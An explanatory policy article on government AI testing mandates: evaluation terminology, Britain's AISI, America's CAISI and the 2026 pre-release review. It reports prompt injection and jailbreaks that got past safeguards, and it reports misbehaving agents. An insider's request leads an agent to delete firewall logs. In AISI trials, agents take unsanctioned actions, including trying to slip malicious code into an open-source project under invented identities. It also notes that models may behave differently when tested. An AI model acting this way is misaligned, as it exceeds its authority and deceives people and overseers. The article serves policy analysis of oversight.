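# Government Mandates for Testing AI: Evaluation, Verification and Assurance, from Frontier Models to Edge Devices

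## What testing, verification and assurance are, and what a government mandate adds

A government mandate for testing AI is a law, order or official assignment that makes someone responsible for finding out what an AI system does. Some mandates give the job to a public body. The AI Security Institute (AISI) in Britain and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States test advanced AI models for their governments. Others put a duty on the companies that build AI or the organisations that use it.

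Most of these arrangements date from 2023 or later. By autumn 2023, seven leading AI companies had promised the White House that "red teams" would attack their models to find flaws. President Biden then ordered the Commerce Department to make developers of high-risk models share their red-team results (Ho, Martin and Tagal, *The Law of Evaluation*, 2026). The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, with separate obligations for general-purpose models that carry systemic risk.

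The vocabulary comes mostly from accounting and the inspection of manufactured goods, and people who work on AI have not always kept the original meanings. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, was still asking the public how to define testing, evaluation, verification and validation when it published a draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) in August. The definitions below are the most widely shared, and an example helps to distinguish them.

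### One claim and the ways to check it

Suppose an electricity utility wants an AI agent to plan its maintenance. An agent is a language model connected to tools, outside data, a memory and permissions on other computers, which let it act. This one would read sensor data from substations and emails from suppliers, then order parts and book repair crews. The sensor data come from the control network, the computers that open and close the breakers. The developer says no attacker can use the agent to attack that network.

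The obvious worry is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the agent will read, such as a supplier's email, and the agent follows them. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, lists it among the risks of using AI with industrial equipment.

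*Evaluation* is the broadest term. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025) uses it for any documented way of determining whether, or how far, something meets a set of criteria. A utility that compares three vendors is evaluating them. *Testing* is a strict method of evaluation that uses a repeatable procedure to measure a defined characteristic. For example, a tester might send the agent 1,000 poisoned emails and count how often it tries to reach the control network.

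Suppose an agent is tested on 1,000 poisoned emails and none of them works. That is useful evidence, but it is far from proof that no attacker can succeed. If each email had a one in a thousand chance of working, independently of the rest, all 1,000 would still fail about 37 per cent of the time (0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37). An attacker with the same number of tries would then have a 63 per cent chance of getting through at least once. This calculation is generous to the agent because it treats attacks as random draws, while real attackers study what failed and try something else. The agent may also behave differently when it is being tested, a possibility that the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts raise in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026).

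*Verification* checks whether a stated claim or specification holds. The developer's claim is too loose to verify. NIST warns that some requirements are hard to turn into something checkable, and that formal verification, a mathematical proof that software meets its specification, is not generally achievable for large models. So the utility has to break the claim into smaller ones, such as that the agent's account has no permission to change anything on the control network, and that data leave that network over a link that lets nothing back in. An engineer can check both against the account settings and the network equipment. CISA and its partners recommend much the same layout, in which operators push data out to the AI system and give it no standing access to the network.

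The developer's claim now rests mostly on wiring that the utility controls, and very little on the model. Verification does not establish whether these were the right things to check. Even if the link runs one way, the agent may still persuade a dispatcher to take the wrong line out of service, or an attacker may come in through a vendor's remote-access connection that nobody thought to put in the specification.

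*Validation* fills that gap by checking whether the system suits its intended use, which, unlike verification, requires knowledge of the user. The international standard vocabulary, ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), also distinguishes the two by time. There, verification confirms that a claim about past events or results is true, while validation confirms that a claim about a future use is plausible.

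An agent could meet every line of its specification and still fail here, because the substations run on old equipment with odd data formats or because its alarms wear out the operators. It is even harder to establish whether the agent reduces outages. Ho and colleagues point out that benchmarks (standard question sets with scores), red teaming, impact assessments and audits cannot establish cause because none of them includes a control group. The utility would have to run the agent at some depots but not others and compare their outages.

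An *audit* gathers information about a product, process or organisation and judges it against requirements set beforehand. It can examine records and habits, which a test cannot. An auditor might find that the developer's own red team discovered a working attack in March and nobody repaired the fault, or that the utility widened the agent's permissions in the first month. ASD's ACSC and its partners describe a similar case, in which an organisation gives a purchasing agent broad access "to reduce friction" and reviews the permissions only once, at the start.

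How much an audit can establish depends on what the auditor is allowed to see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance for the leading AI companies. At the lowest, auditors have a few weeks, can query several versions of the model, and see limited non-public information. The next level takes months and adds staff interviews, internal documents and deeper access to the system. At the highest, auditors check continuously, with a full understanding of the company's systems and hardware, and look for active attempts to deceive them. The utility's developer could hide the March attack and still pass at the lowest level, but this would be much harder at the highest.

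*Assurance* means building justified confidence from all this evidence and communicating it to somebody who has to decide. For the utility, that means making a reasoned case to its board or a regulator that this agent is safe enough for this job. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) contrasts assurance with audit. In the paper's usage, an audit examines outcomes, mostly after deployment, and looks for fault, while assurance also covers the process that produced the system, continues throughout the system's life and aims at improvement. The paper acknowledges that other researchers use "audit" for the entire activity, and the contrast is partly a choice of emphasis. The evidence that the paper's approach works is early. It comes from trying a prototype on a document-tagging tool at a large firm and a housing-allocation tool at a public agency, and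 from interviews with six experts.

Assurance can also be wrong. If nobody tested the vendor's remote-access line, a well-argued report will carry the omission straight to the board.

*Conformity assessment* means demonstrating that something fulfils specified requirements. ISO/IEC count testing, audit, verification and validation among its activities, but in law the phrase usually refers to a set procedure that a product must pass. It lets the utility judge the agent against requirements that the developer did not write, but suitable ones are hard to find. CISA and its partners observe that current international AI standards mostly suit office computing and that standards for industrial control are lacking. An assessor could show that the agent meets the European baseline for AI cyber security without answering the question about the breakers.

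If the assessment goes well, someone issues a statement of the result, which ISO/IEC call a declaration if it comes from the developer and *certification* if it comes from an independent body. The developer's sentence about the control network is therefore, at best, a declaration. A certificate would be worth more, but it would cover only the scope written on it. If the developer replaces the underlying model in July, a certificate for the June version offers little reassurance about the new one until the certifier repeats the work. Neither a declaration nor a certificate is, by itself, a legal guarantee.

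*Accreditation* is a formal finding that a testing, auditing or certifying body is competent, impartial and consistent. A utility that hires an accredited certifier knows that someone has assessed the certifier, but learns nothing more about the agent. In September 2025, no organisation with national accreditation was certifying AI assurance skills in Britain, according to the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025).

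Assessors are also classified in the standard vocabulary by their interest in the outcome. The first party is the maker of the product, including any consultant who works under the maker's control. The second party has a user's interest in the product, as a buyer does. The third party is independent of the maker and has no user's interest. Kim and colleagues use a looser definition of third party, which includes anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. The difference matters to a utility reading a "third-party" report that the developer commissioned. ISO/IEC list regulators who protect consumers and the public among the bodies that represent users, so in their terms a state tester may be a second party, even if it is independent of the company.

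### The model and the system around it

Test reports often use the same words for a model and a system. A model is the trained network that turns inputs into outputs. A system is the model together with its tools, data, permissions, interfaces and the people who work with it. The British CDDO's *How do we test and assure AI in Government?* (2025) centres its advice to public-sector teams on this distinction, using "evaluation" for the model and "testing" for the whole system. This conflicts with NIST's usage, in which testing is a kind of evaluation, but the guidance is right that a team needs to examine both the model and the system.

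A model evaluation could measure how readily the model obeys instructions hidden in an email, but not what happens next, because that depends on the model's permissions. The same weakness would produce a bad work order at a utility with a one-way data link, and possibly a blackout at one where the model has an administrator's account on the control network. ASD's ACSC and its partners give a small example in which a malicious insider asks a software-update agent to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to.

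Knowledge is divided in the same way, since developers rarely know how customers will use their models and customers lack the developers' technical insight. Engineers normally test a complicated product's parts and then the connections between them, but NIST cautions that this works poorly for many AI systems because their parts affect one another unpredictably. A component that performs well in one setting may not do so in another, and a model that performs well may not do so after a developer shrinks it to fit on a device.

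The utility should therefore test the agent in increasingly realistic settings. CISA and its partners recommend starting on dedicated test equipment, then moving to realistic systems with actual hardware attached but no live load, and only then going into production.

Model evaluation is still necessary. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that dangerous capabilities arise in training, that every system built on the model inherits them, and that they cannot be seen from any single application. A utility testing its maintenance agent would have no reason to check whether the model can help someone make a biological weapon. Someone else has to check that, preferably once, on the model itself. But the utility's question about breakers is mostly about the system, and a government that tests only models will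 not answer it.

### What a mandate adds

A mandate settles who has to test an AI system and whether they can get the access they need, but it does not make the test more accurate. Ho and colleagues describe a law school, with experts in AI governance on its staff, that nearly signed a licence forbidding any "test or review" of an AI product before last-minute negotiation removed the clause. A US federal agency would have been in a stronger position, because White House budget office guidance requires agencies to write contracts that preserve their ability to test AI tools for public-facing or high-stakes use. The UK government names poor access to information as one of four barriers to outside assurance. Companies withhold training data, models or internal records to protect trade secrets or because they worry about the security of their systems.

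The word "mandate" has two meanings here. It can be a task given to a public body to find out what AI models can do, or a duty placed on developers or users to test before release or deployment. Either can exist without the other. A public body can have the task even if no company has a duty to let it in, and Schwab and colleagues found that governments in their sample gave almost none of their evaluation bodies the power to act on their findings. US agencies, by contrast, have a duty to test their own high-impact AI, which they carry out themselves without a central tester.

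Schwab and colleagues counted a legal provision as covering evaluation or verification only if it specified who had to measure or check what. A rule that requires an annual audit but doesn't specify what the auditor must examine does not qualify, and rightly so, because a company could comply by auditing almost anything.

Four questions bring out most of the differences between regimes:

1. Who must test? It may be the developer, the user, a public body, an outside assessor or nobody.
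2. Who may demand access, and to what? Querying a finished product is one thing, and reading the company's internal records is another.
3. What triggers the test? Candidates include a release, a purchase, a risky use, and the amount of computing that went into training.
4. What follows from a bad result? A regulator might block the release or order a repair. In many regimes the tester can only send a report.

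If no sector rule applies to the utility, nobody has to test the agent, because the cyber security agencies' guidance is only advisory. Access depends on the contract, so the agencies urge operators to negotiate for details of the AI features, notice when the vendor finds that the AI can give improper advice, and a way to switch those features off. The trigger for testing is the utility's own decision to buy. After a bad result, the utility can decline to buy the agent, but the developer can still sell it to other utilities.

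The answers are firmer for a US federal agency, which must test a high-impact system in realistic conditions before deployment. A reviewer who did not build the case must also look for gaps in the impact assessment. But that reviewer works inside the agency, so the same agency buys, tests and judges the system. Ho and colleagues name independence as one of the two central problems of such regimes, with money and staff as the other. They also stress that the duty is fragile, since it rests on executive orders and budget office memoranda that the next administration can withdraw.

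### Testing among the other policy tools

Governments have other ways to limit harm from AI, and several require no testing. Schwab and colleagues' distinction between kinds of prohibition explains much of why some tools need tests and others do not. A ban on what a system *can do* implies evaluation in advance, since nobody can enforce it without knowing the system's capabilities. A ban on a particular *use* requires policing conduct. A ban on a harmful *outcome* relies on incident reports and liability after the event. Roughly the same reasoning applies to the wider set of tools.

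| Tool | What sets it in motion | Does it need a test result? |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | A duty or request to publish or hand over information | No, though test results may be part of the information |
| Incident reporting | A serious harm | No |
| Liability | A harm and somebody who claims for it | No, though test records can become evidence of care or neglect |
| Procurement conditions | A purchase | Only if the buyer writes testing into the contract |
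| Computing thresholds | The amount of computation used in training | No; a threshold often decides who has to test |
| Export controls | A transfer abroad of listed goods or technology | Not if the list goes by hardware specifications; yes if it goes by what a model can do |
| Licensing | An application to build, release or operate | Only if the licence depends on capability or safety |

Computing thresholds are the easiest to mistake for testing. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model has the high-impact capabilities that mark systemic risk once its training takes more than 10^25 operations. California's Senate Bill 53 sets its threshold for a "frontier model", meaning one of the most capable class, ten times higher, at 10^26. A regulator can apply either threshold from training records or an estimate, before anyone has tested the model. But the amount of computation used in training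 is at most a rough guide to a model's behaviour. The utility's agent, for example, might run on a modest model far below both thresholds and still have an administrator's account.

Licensing is the strongest tool in the table because the applicant has to wait for approval, but most governments cannot use it on frontier developers. Schwab and colleagues studied states with no domestic frontier developer and note that each must govern models built by companies it cannot license or tax. Such a state can still attach conditions to what its ministries buy and require its own utilities to report accidents.

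Anton Leicht, a critic whose argument Schwab and colleagues set out at length, concludes that these states should concentrate on how organisations deploy AI and stop trying to constrain developers. He has a good case for the control network. The one-way link, the narrow permissions and the off switch are all deployment decisions, and a government could require them of every utility without evaluating any model. His case is weaker for capabilities that do damage wherever the model runs. If a model can substantially help someone build a biological weapon, a rule for utilities will not reduce that risk, and an incident report will arrive only after the attack.

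## Testing by agreement: government institutes without power to compel

Before a frontier model goes on sale, its developer usually holds the only copies. A government needs access to one to test whether the model could help someone build a weapon, but neither AISI in Britain nor CAISI in the United States can demand it. Both rely on agreements that developers are free to refuse. By May 2026, five of the largest developers had signed with CAISI. But the developer still decides what happens after the test, and outsiders can interfere with an agreement, as the White House did in September 2026.

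### What an access agreement covers

In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements let the government evaluate models before and after public release and do research with the companies, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently hand over versions with the safeguards reduced or removed.

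Safeguards are the training and filters that make a model refuse dangerous requests. A tester who asks a model with its safeguards on for help with a pathogen will mostly learn that it refuses, and will learn little about how much it knows or how much an attacker could extract by getting around the refusal. With the safeguards off, the tester can measure the capability directly, and then test the safeguards separately.

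Specialists from other parts of government can join the tests, and the agreements allow for work in classified settings. Access to this expertise is a large part of what a developer gains, since its own red team cannot normally consult classified weapons research.

The institute reports its findings to its own government and to the developer, which may repair the fault, and sometimes publishes them. One British result suggests what repairs can achieve. AISI's testers look for "universal jailbreaks", general methods of getting round a model's safety rules. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says the time they needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and a later one, roughly a 40-fold increase. They still found some way past the safeguards of every system they tested. AISI's contribution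 to the improvement is also hard to measure, because the companies had their own reasons to strengthen their safeguards and nobody has compared them with a similar company whose models AISI had not tested.

If AISI found, three days before a model's release, that the model could plan a serious cyber attack, it could tell the developer and ministers, but it could not order the developer to fix the model or postpone the release.

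### AISI from summit to Trends Report

The British government founded AISI in November 2023, around the time of the first international summit on AI safety. According to AISI's log of its work, it had added 23 researchers and begun pre-deployment testing by February 2024, and had a technical team of more than 30 by that May. AISI now says it has over 100 technical staff, £66 million a year, and priority access to public computing worth more than £1.5 billion.

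Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, count recruitment among AISI's successes, since it has drawn technical talent into government despite paying less than the private sector. Some of that talent came from the companies whose models it tests. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead the governance team at OpenAI, and other senior staff have led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A tester needs people who know how these models work, and many of them work for the developers, so AISI depends on the industry for expertise as well as for access.

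In February 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. As technology secretary, Kyle (2025) told Parliament in *AI Security Institute* that the team's work "doesn't centre on freedom of speech" or on deciding what counts as bias. It would focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and a new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office. He also promised that AISI would test models, open or closed, wherever they came from.

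Kyle presented the new name as a better description of what the team had always done, which is partly convincing. AISI still lists research on whether models behave as intended, whether people could control a model that didn't, and how AI might influence users' views, so its programme remained broader than "security" suggests. But under the statement, other parts of government, not AISI, would deal with bias and discrimination.

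The *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 was AISI's first public summary of its results, drawing on two years of tests and more than 30 models. According to the UK government's summary, models in 2025 succeeded at about 50 per cent of apprentice-level cyber tasks, up from less than 9 per cent in 2023. They could finish hour-long software tasks more than 40 per cent of the time, up from less than 5 per cent two years earlier. They beat PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge. The length of some cyber tasks that models could complete unaided was doubling roughly every eight months, and by spring 2026 AISI was reporting that the doubling had sped up.

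The government described these results as performance in controlled tests, not as a forecast or an assessment of the risks in real use. The report made no policy recommendations. This restraint probably helps AISI keep the companies' trust, but ministers must decide for themselves how to respond to a score of 50 per cent.

### The American center and its missing reports

President Biden provided for the American institute in a 2023 executive order, and it made its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in 2024. It continued testing after the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, although many people had expected it to give up safety work to promote AI. By the time it announced the three new agreements on 5 May 2026, it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as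 White House pivots toward safety* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were now also working under updated terms.

It did this on a small budget. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts it at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. Its leadership was also unstable. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, reportedly lasted four days as director in the spring. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned within months, and the head of NIST has since also served as acting director.

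The center's official remit is also wider than testing. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, titled with the center's new name as of October 2026, directs it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyber, biological and chemical weapons, and to examine foreign models for hidden malicious behaviour. The center is also meant to be industry's main point of contact in the government and to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. It is awkward for a small office to test companies' products at home while defending the same companies overseas, even if its scientists are scrupulous.

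Publishing those scientists' work would make it easier for outsiders to judge. The Commerce Department took down its announcement of the new agreements on 11 May, Reuters reported in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026), and the link later led to the center's own site. A month later, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relayed an account from several unnamed people that the administration had told the center to stop publishing reports on leading models' capabilities.

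The Associated Press story supports the main point. In November, it described the center as having stopped publishing its research, and it dated the first questions from Congress to August. But the halt was not complete. The center's page lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, after the reports of a ban. In July the center and AISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, another Chinese model. The administration most likely stopped reports devoted to American models and let those on Chinese models continue, but this is an inference from what the center published.

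There is a case for some secrecy, because a detailed account of what a model can do for a hacker would help hackers, and the government can act on a classified finding without telling anyone else. But people outside the government then can't use the findings. The Associated Press compares the center with the US road safety agency, which crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets standards based on them. Car buyers can look up those results, but an electricity utility choosing a model for its maintenance agent would learn nothing from an evaluation the government kept secret.

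The center's independence also came into question in the autumn. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to transfer three of the center's senior officials to the White House. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the center's officials to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that political staff could soften findings to suit the industry. Others think that closeness to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money, which it plainly needs, and both groups could be right.

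### The international network and the test of Kimi K3

A frontier model often goes on sale in dozens of countries, few of which have enough specialists to test it properly, so it makes sense for them to share the work. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count ten other countries, including France and Japan, that have set up bodies resembling AISI, often with British help. The institutes' network, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

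The network deals mainly with methods, as its new name suggests. In July 2025 AISI published the results of a joint exercise in testing agents, which covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyber security. Members met in Seoul in July 2026 to continue drawing up best practice. Shared practice is useful because two institutes that test the same model in different ways can get different results and not know why. But the network does not give members access to models that developers want to withhold.

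Britain and the United States agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly and share access to them, and late that year they examined Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Their assessment of Kimi K3 came after the model's launch. Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, launched it on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, by 27 July. Anyone with enough hardware would then be able to run the model, and nobody could withdraw it. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared between those dates.

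One of the tests used a cyber range, a simulated company network built for practising attacks. The attack route has 32 steps across four connected sections of the network. Evaluators gave Kimi K3 a foothold inside the network, and it had to find the route itself. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that it completed the whole route in one of ten attempts. This shows that Kimi K3 can complete the attack, but ten attempts are too few to show much about how often it would succeed. If the attempts were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 0.3 to 45 per cent.

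The evaluators had also deliberately made the range vulnerable and put no active defenders in it, so they concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

In another set of tasks, models had to turn a software flaw into a full exploit, one that lets the attacker run any code on the target. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the leading American models succeeded in 20 of 41 tasks, while neither Kimi K3 nor GLM-5.2 succeeded in any. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 trailed frontier American models in cyber capability.

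That information was timely for a government deciding how urgently to patch its systems. The government could soon have obtained it regardless of any access agreement, since any institute can test an open-weight model after publication without asking the developer. AISI planned to do that with Kimi K3. But in the days before publication, Moonshot could still have changed its plans. If the results had been alarming, AISI and CAISI could have published a warning, but they could not have made Moonshot wait. Moonshot later released the weights.

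### Who tests first

The most serious challenge to testing by agreement came from the US government, which had its own institute. On 24 September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber security, and notes that a British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day.

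A senior American official told Politico that the aim was to secure US systems before partners received the models. "Because they're American companies," the official said, adding that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. The policy is more reasonable than it may seem in Britain, because a model that is very good at finding software flaws endangers every unpatched system, and each extra organisation with early access adds another way for it to leak. The US government also had its own pre-release review to run under Executive Order 14409.

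An American test did not have to rule out a British one, as long as both took place before release. In July the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that AISI was receiving recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before deployment. By September the order of testing had started to matter. Anthropic had released its Mythos 5.1 model only to a group of American organisations and had not given it to AISI. Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

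If AISI did not get early access to a model, it could buy access once the model was on general sale, but it would miss the weeks when problems are easiest to fix. Mythos 5.1 was not for sale in Britain, so AISI did not have that option.

The dispute was short. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request and that developers could again give AISI early access. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), Reuters' version of the story in the Straits Times, describes this as a softening towards international safety work. Representatives of President Trump and the two companies had not responded to Reuters' requests for comment, so the evidence for the reversal is weaker than for the request.

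Still, the episode showed how little it takes to interrupt the arrangement. The American official's stated reason had nothing to do with the quality of AISI's tests. An office in Washington made an informal request, and one of the two companies appears to have complied. The reported reversal was just as informal, and the same office could presumably ask again before the next release.

### Whether Britain should compel access

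In July, the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent British research group on data and AI, had already proposed a dedicated regulator. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) summarises the proposal, under which the regulator would have the power to compel access for testing, set conditions for a model's release and intervene after finding harm. The institute praised AISI's technical ability but objected that AISI relies on companies' cooperation and has no connection to regulatory action, so Britain may identify a risk and then fail to prevent it.

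Another argument for compulsion is that developers who volunteer for testing are not a random sample. The developer with the most to hide has the best reason to decline a test, and under the present system it would lose only some goodwill by declining. Narayan's list of cooperating companies was strong but contained only three names.

Ministers have defended the voluntary system without promising to keep it. In the same evidence to Parliament in July, Narayan accepted that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach. The main argument for waiting is the quality of the access AISI has now. AISI describes its access to companies' development methods as privileged, and says it can support their decisions about safety. A law can require a company to hand over a model by a certain date, but it is much harder to make engineers volunteer their concerns, and a firm that expects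 a penalty will probably route every answer through its lawyers.

Drafting such a law would also be difficult. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) points out that it would have to specify whether the test covers the base model alone or an agent with tools, passwords and a network connection. A duty limited to the base model would miss much of the danger, but extending it to agents would require Parliament to say which of the thousands of possible combinations a developer must submit.

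These are good reasons to write the law carefully, but weaker reasons to have no law. If the main developers already submit their models, a duty to do so should add little to their work, and it would also bind developers that do not. Deeper cooperation could remain voluntary, but nobody can know in advance whether it would survive. The Ada Lovelace Institute's plan gives the powers to a regulator, which might let AISI continue as a scientific partner, but companies would wonder how much of what they told AISI would reach the regulator. Whether they kept cooperating would depend a good deal on the rules for sharing information between the two bodies.

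AISI's own tests have since produced evidence for both sides. In late July it ran 122 cyber tests with agents built on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of them. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a real open-source project and invented online identities to win over its maintainer. The attempt failed, and AISI identified no real-world harm. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters to test the limits of the agents' abilities.

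Supporters of a statute can fairly argue that models capable of this should not be released to the public on the developer's word alone. A developer could also fairly reply that the statute would require it to give an unguarded model to a laboratory that had let one reach strangers. Any power to compel access should therefore come with security duties for the tester.

It is less clear that a statute would have helped in September. Parliament can require a test before a model is offered in Britain, but Anthropic was not offering Mythos 5.1 there, so the requirement would not have applied. For a model that Anthropic did want to sell in Britain, a legal duty would have given it a reason to press Washington for permission. The duty would also have given it a reason to launch in Britain later or not at all, though a country with a larger market could bargain harder.

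The government has since taken a modest step, announcing a package of AI security measures in October. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) says the package includes changes to legislation and new arrangements for responding to incidents. Later that month, *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) described AISI as treading "a delicate path" between keeping Britain in touch with American and Chinese progress and responding to louder calls for regulation. In mid-November, Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote that the institute still had no legal power to make a company share a model. They think it should start to prove its worth in ways that do not depend on its relationships with the frontier developers.

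## The US pre-release review of 2026: voluntary test or licence?

CAISI tests frontier models only by agreement, and the pre-release review that President Trump set up in early June 2026 through Executive Order 14409 is also voluntary, at least on paper. Later that month, however, the US government forced two Anthropic models off the market three days after their launch and got OpenAI to offer its next model to only about 20 companies at first. Critics on the left and the right say the United States now has a licensing system for AI that Congress never passed. Much of their evidence comes from what officials did outside the order.

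### Section 3 of the order

Section 3 of the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave the Treasury, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) 60 days to build the review. The NSA intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks.

The agencies start with a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities and a threshold on it. The benchmark covers nothing else, so a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone build a biological weapon would fall outside the review. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) makes a decent argument for this narrow scope. A model either exploits a software flaw or it doesn't, so testers can agree on that result more easily than on whether a model helps with a bioweapon.

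A model past the threshold is a "covered frontier model". While a model is in development, its developer can ask whether it will count as one. The NSA director decides after consulting CISA, the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser.

The developer of a covered model can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order sets no end to the partners' "early" access and no date by which everyone else gets the model. A developer could give a model to the government on 1 March and to partners on 31 March, then keep it from the public for a year, and still comply with the order. Many press accounts wrongly described the 30 days as the period before public release.

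The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together, with the aim of strengthening the cyber security of critical infrastructure. Another part of the order directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to such models. An electricity utility could use a few weeks' head start to find flaws in its own network before attackers have the same tool. But the order contains no criteria for choosing partners, so the utility would not know whether it qualified.

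Finally, clause 3(c) states that nothing in the section "shall be construed to authorize" a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. Defenders of the order rely heavily on this clause. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser until March, rejected comparisons with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines before sale. According to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight*, he said the order "expressly forbids" a new licensing regime.

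The wording only stops an agency from citing section 3 as its authority for a licence. An agency can still use any power it has under another law, and section 5 of the order expressly preserves those powers. Under section 5, the order also creates no right that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer who thought an agency had created a licence would have to sue on other grounds.

Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* describes a leaked earlier draft, from May, under which companies could voluntarily give the government access up to 90 days before wider release. Trump called off the signing because he worried about slowing American companies. Press reports cited in the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) say Sacks had pressed for the delay and dropped his opposition once the window was cut to 30 days. The final version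 also added clause 3(c). Both versions were voluntary, so the main practical change was the shorter window.

### Anthropic's 19-day shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations for defensive cyber security.

On 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive from the Commerce Department barring all foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls this the first known American use of export controls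 on a particular frontier model.

Officials had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complained that the directive gave no details of the concern and that the government had offered only verbal evidence.

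Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that all of them could produce the exploit code, including Anthropic's own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had a stake in the result, but it named the models, and officials with the Amazon report could have repeated the test in an afternoon. If the result is right, the ban kept very little from attackers, who could have used any of the other models.

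On 26 June Commerce allowed Mythos 5 back for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside its testers, and computing power for its research. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Commerce dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments.

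Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the result on X, writing that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5" (quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*).

### OpenAI's limited preview

While Fable 5 was still offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

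On 26 June OpenAI opened a preview to about 20 companies. Accounts differ on the government's part in choosing them. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. But according to The Decoder, citing a report on a memo to staff, chief executive Sam Altman had told employees that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis". The memo is probably more reliable, since Altman had less reason to be diplomatic in it.

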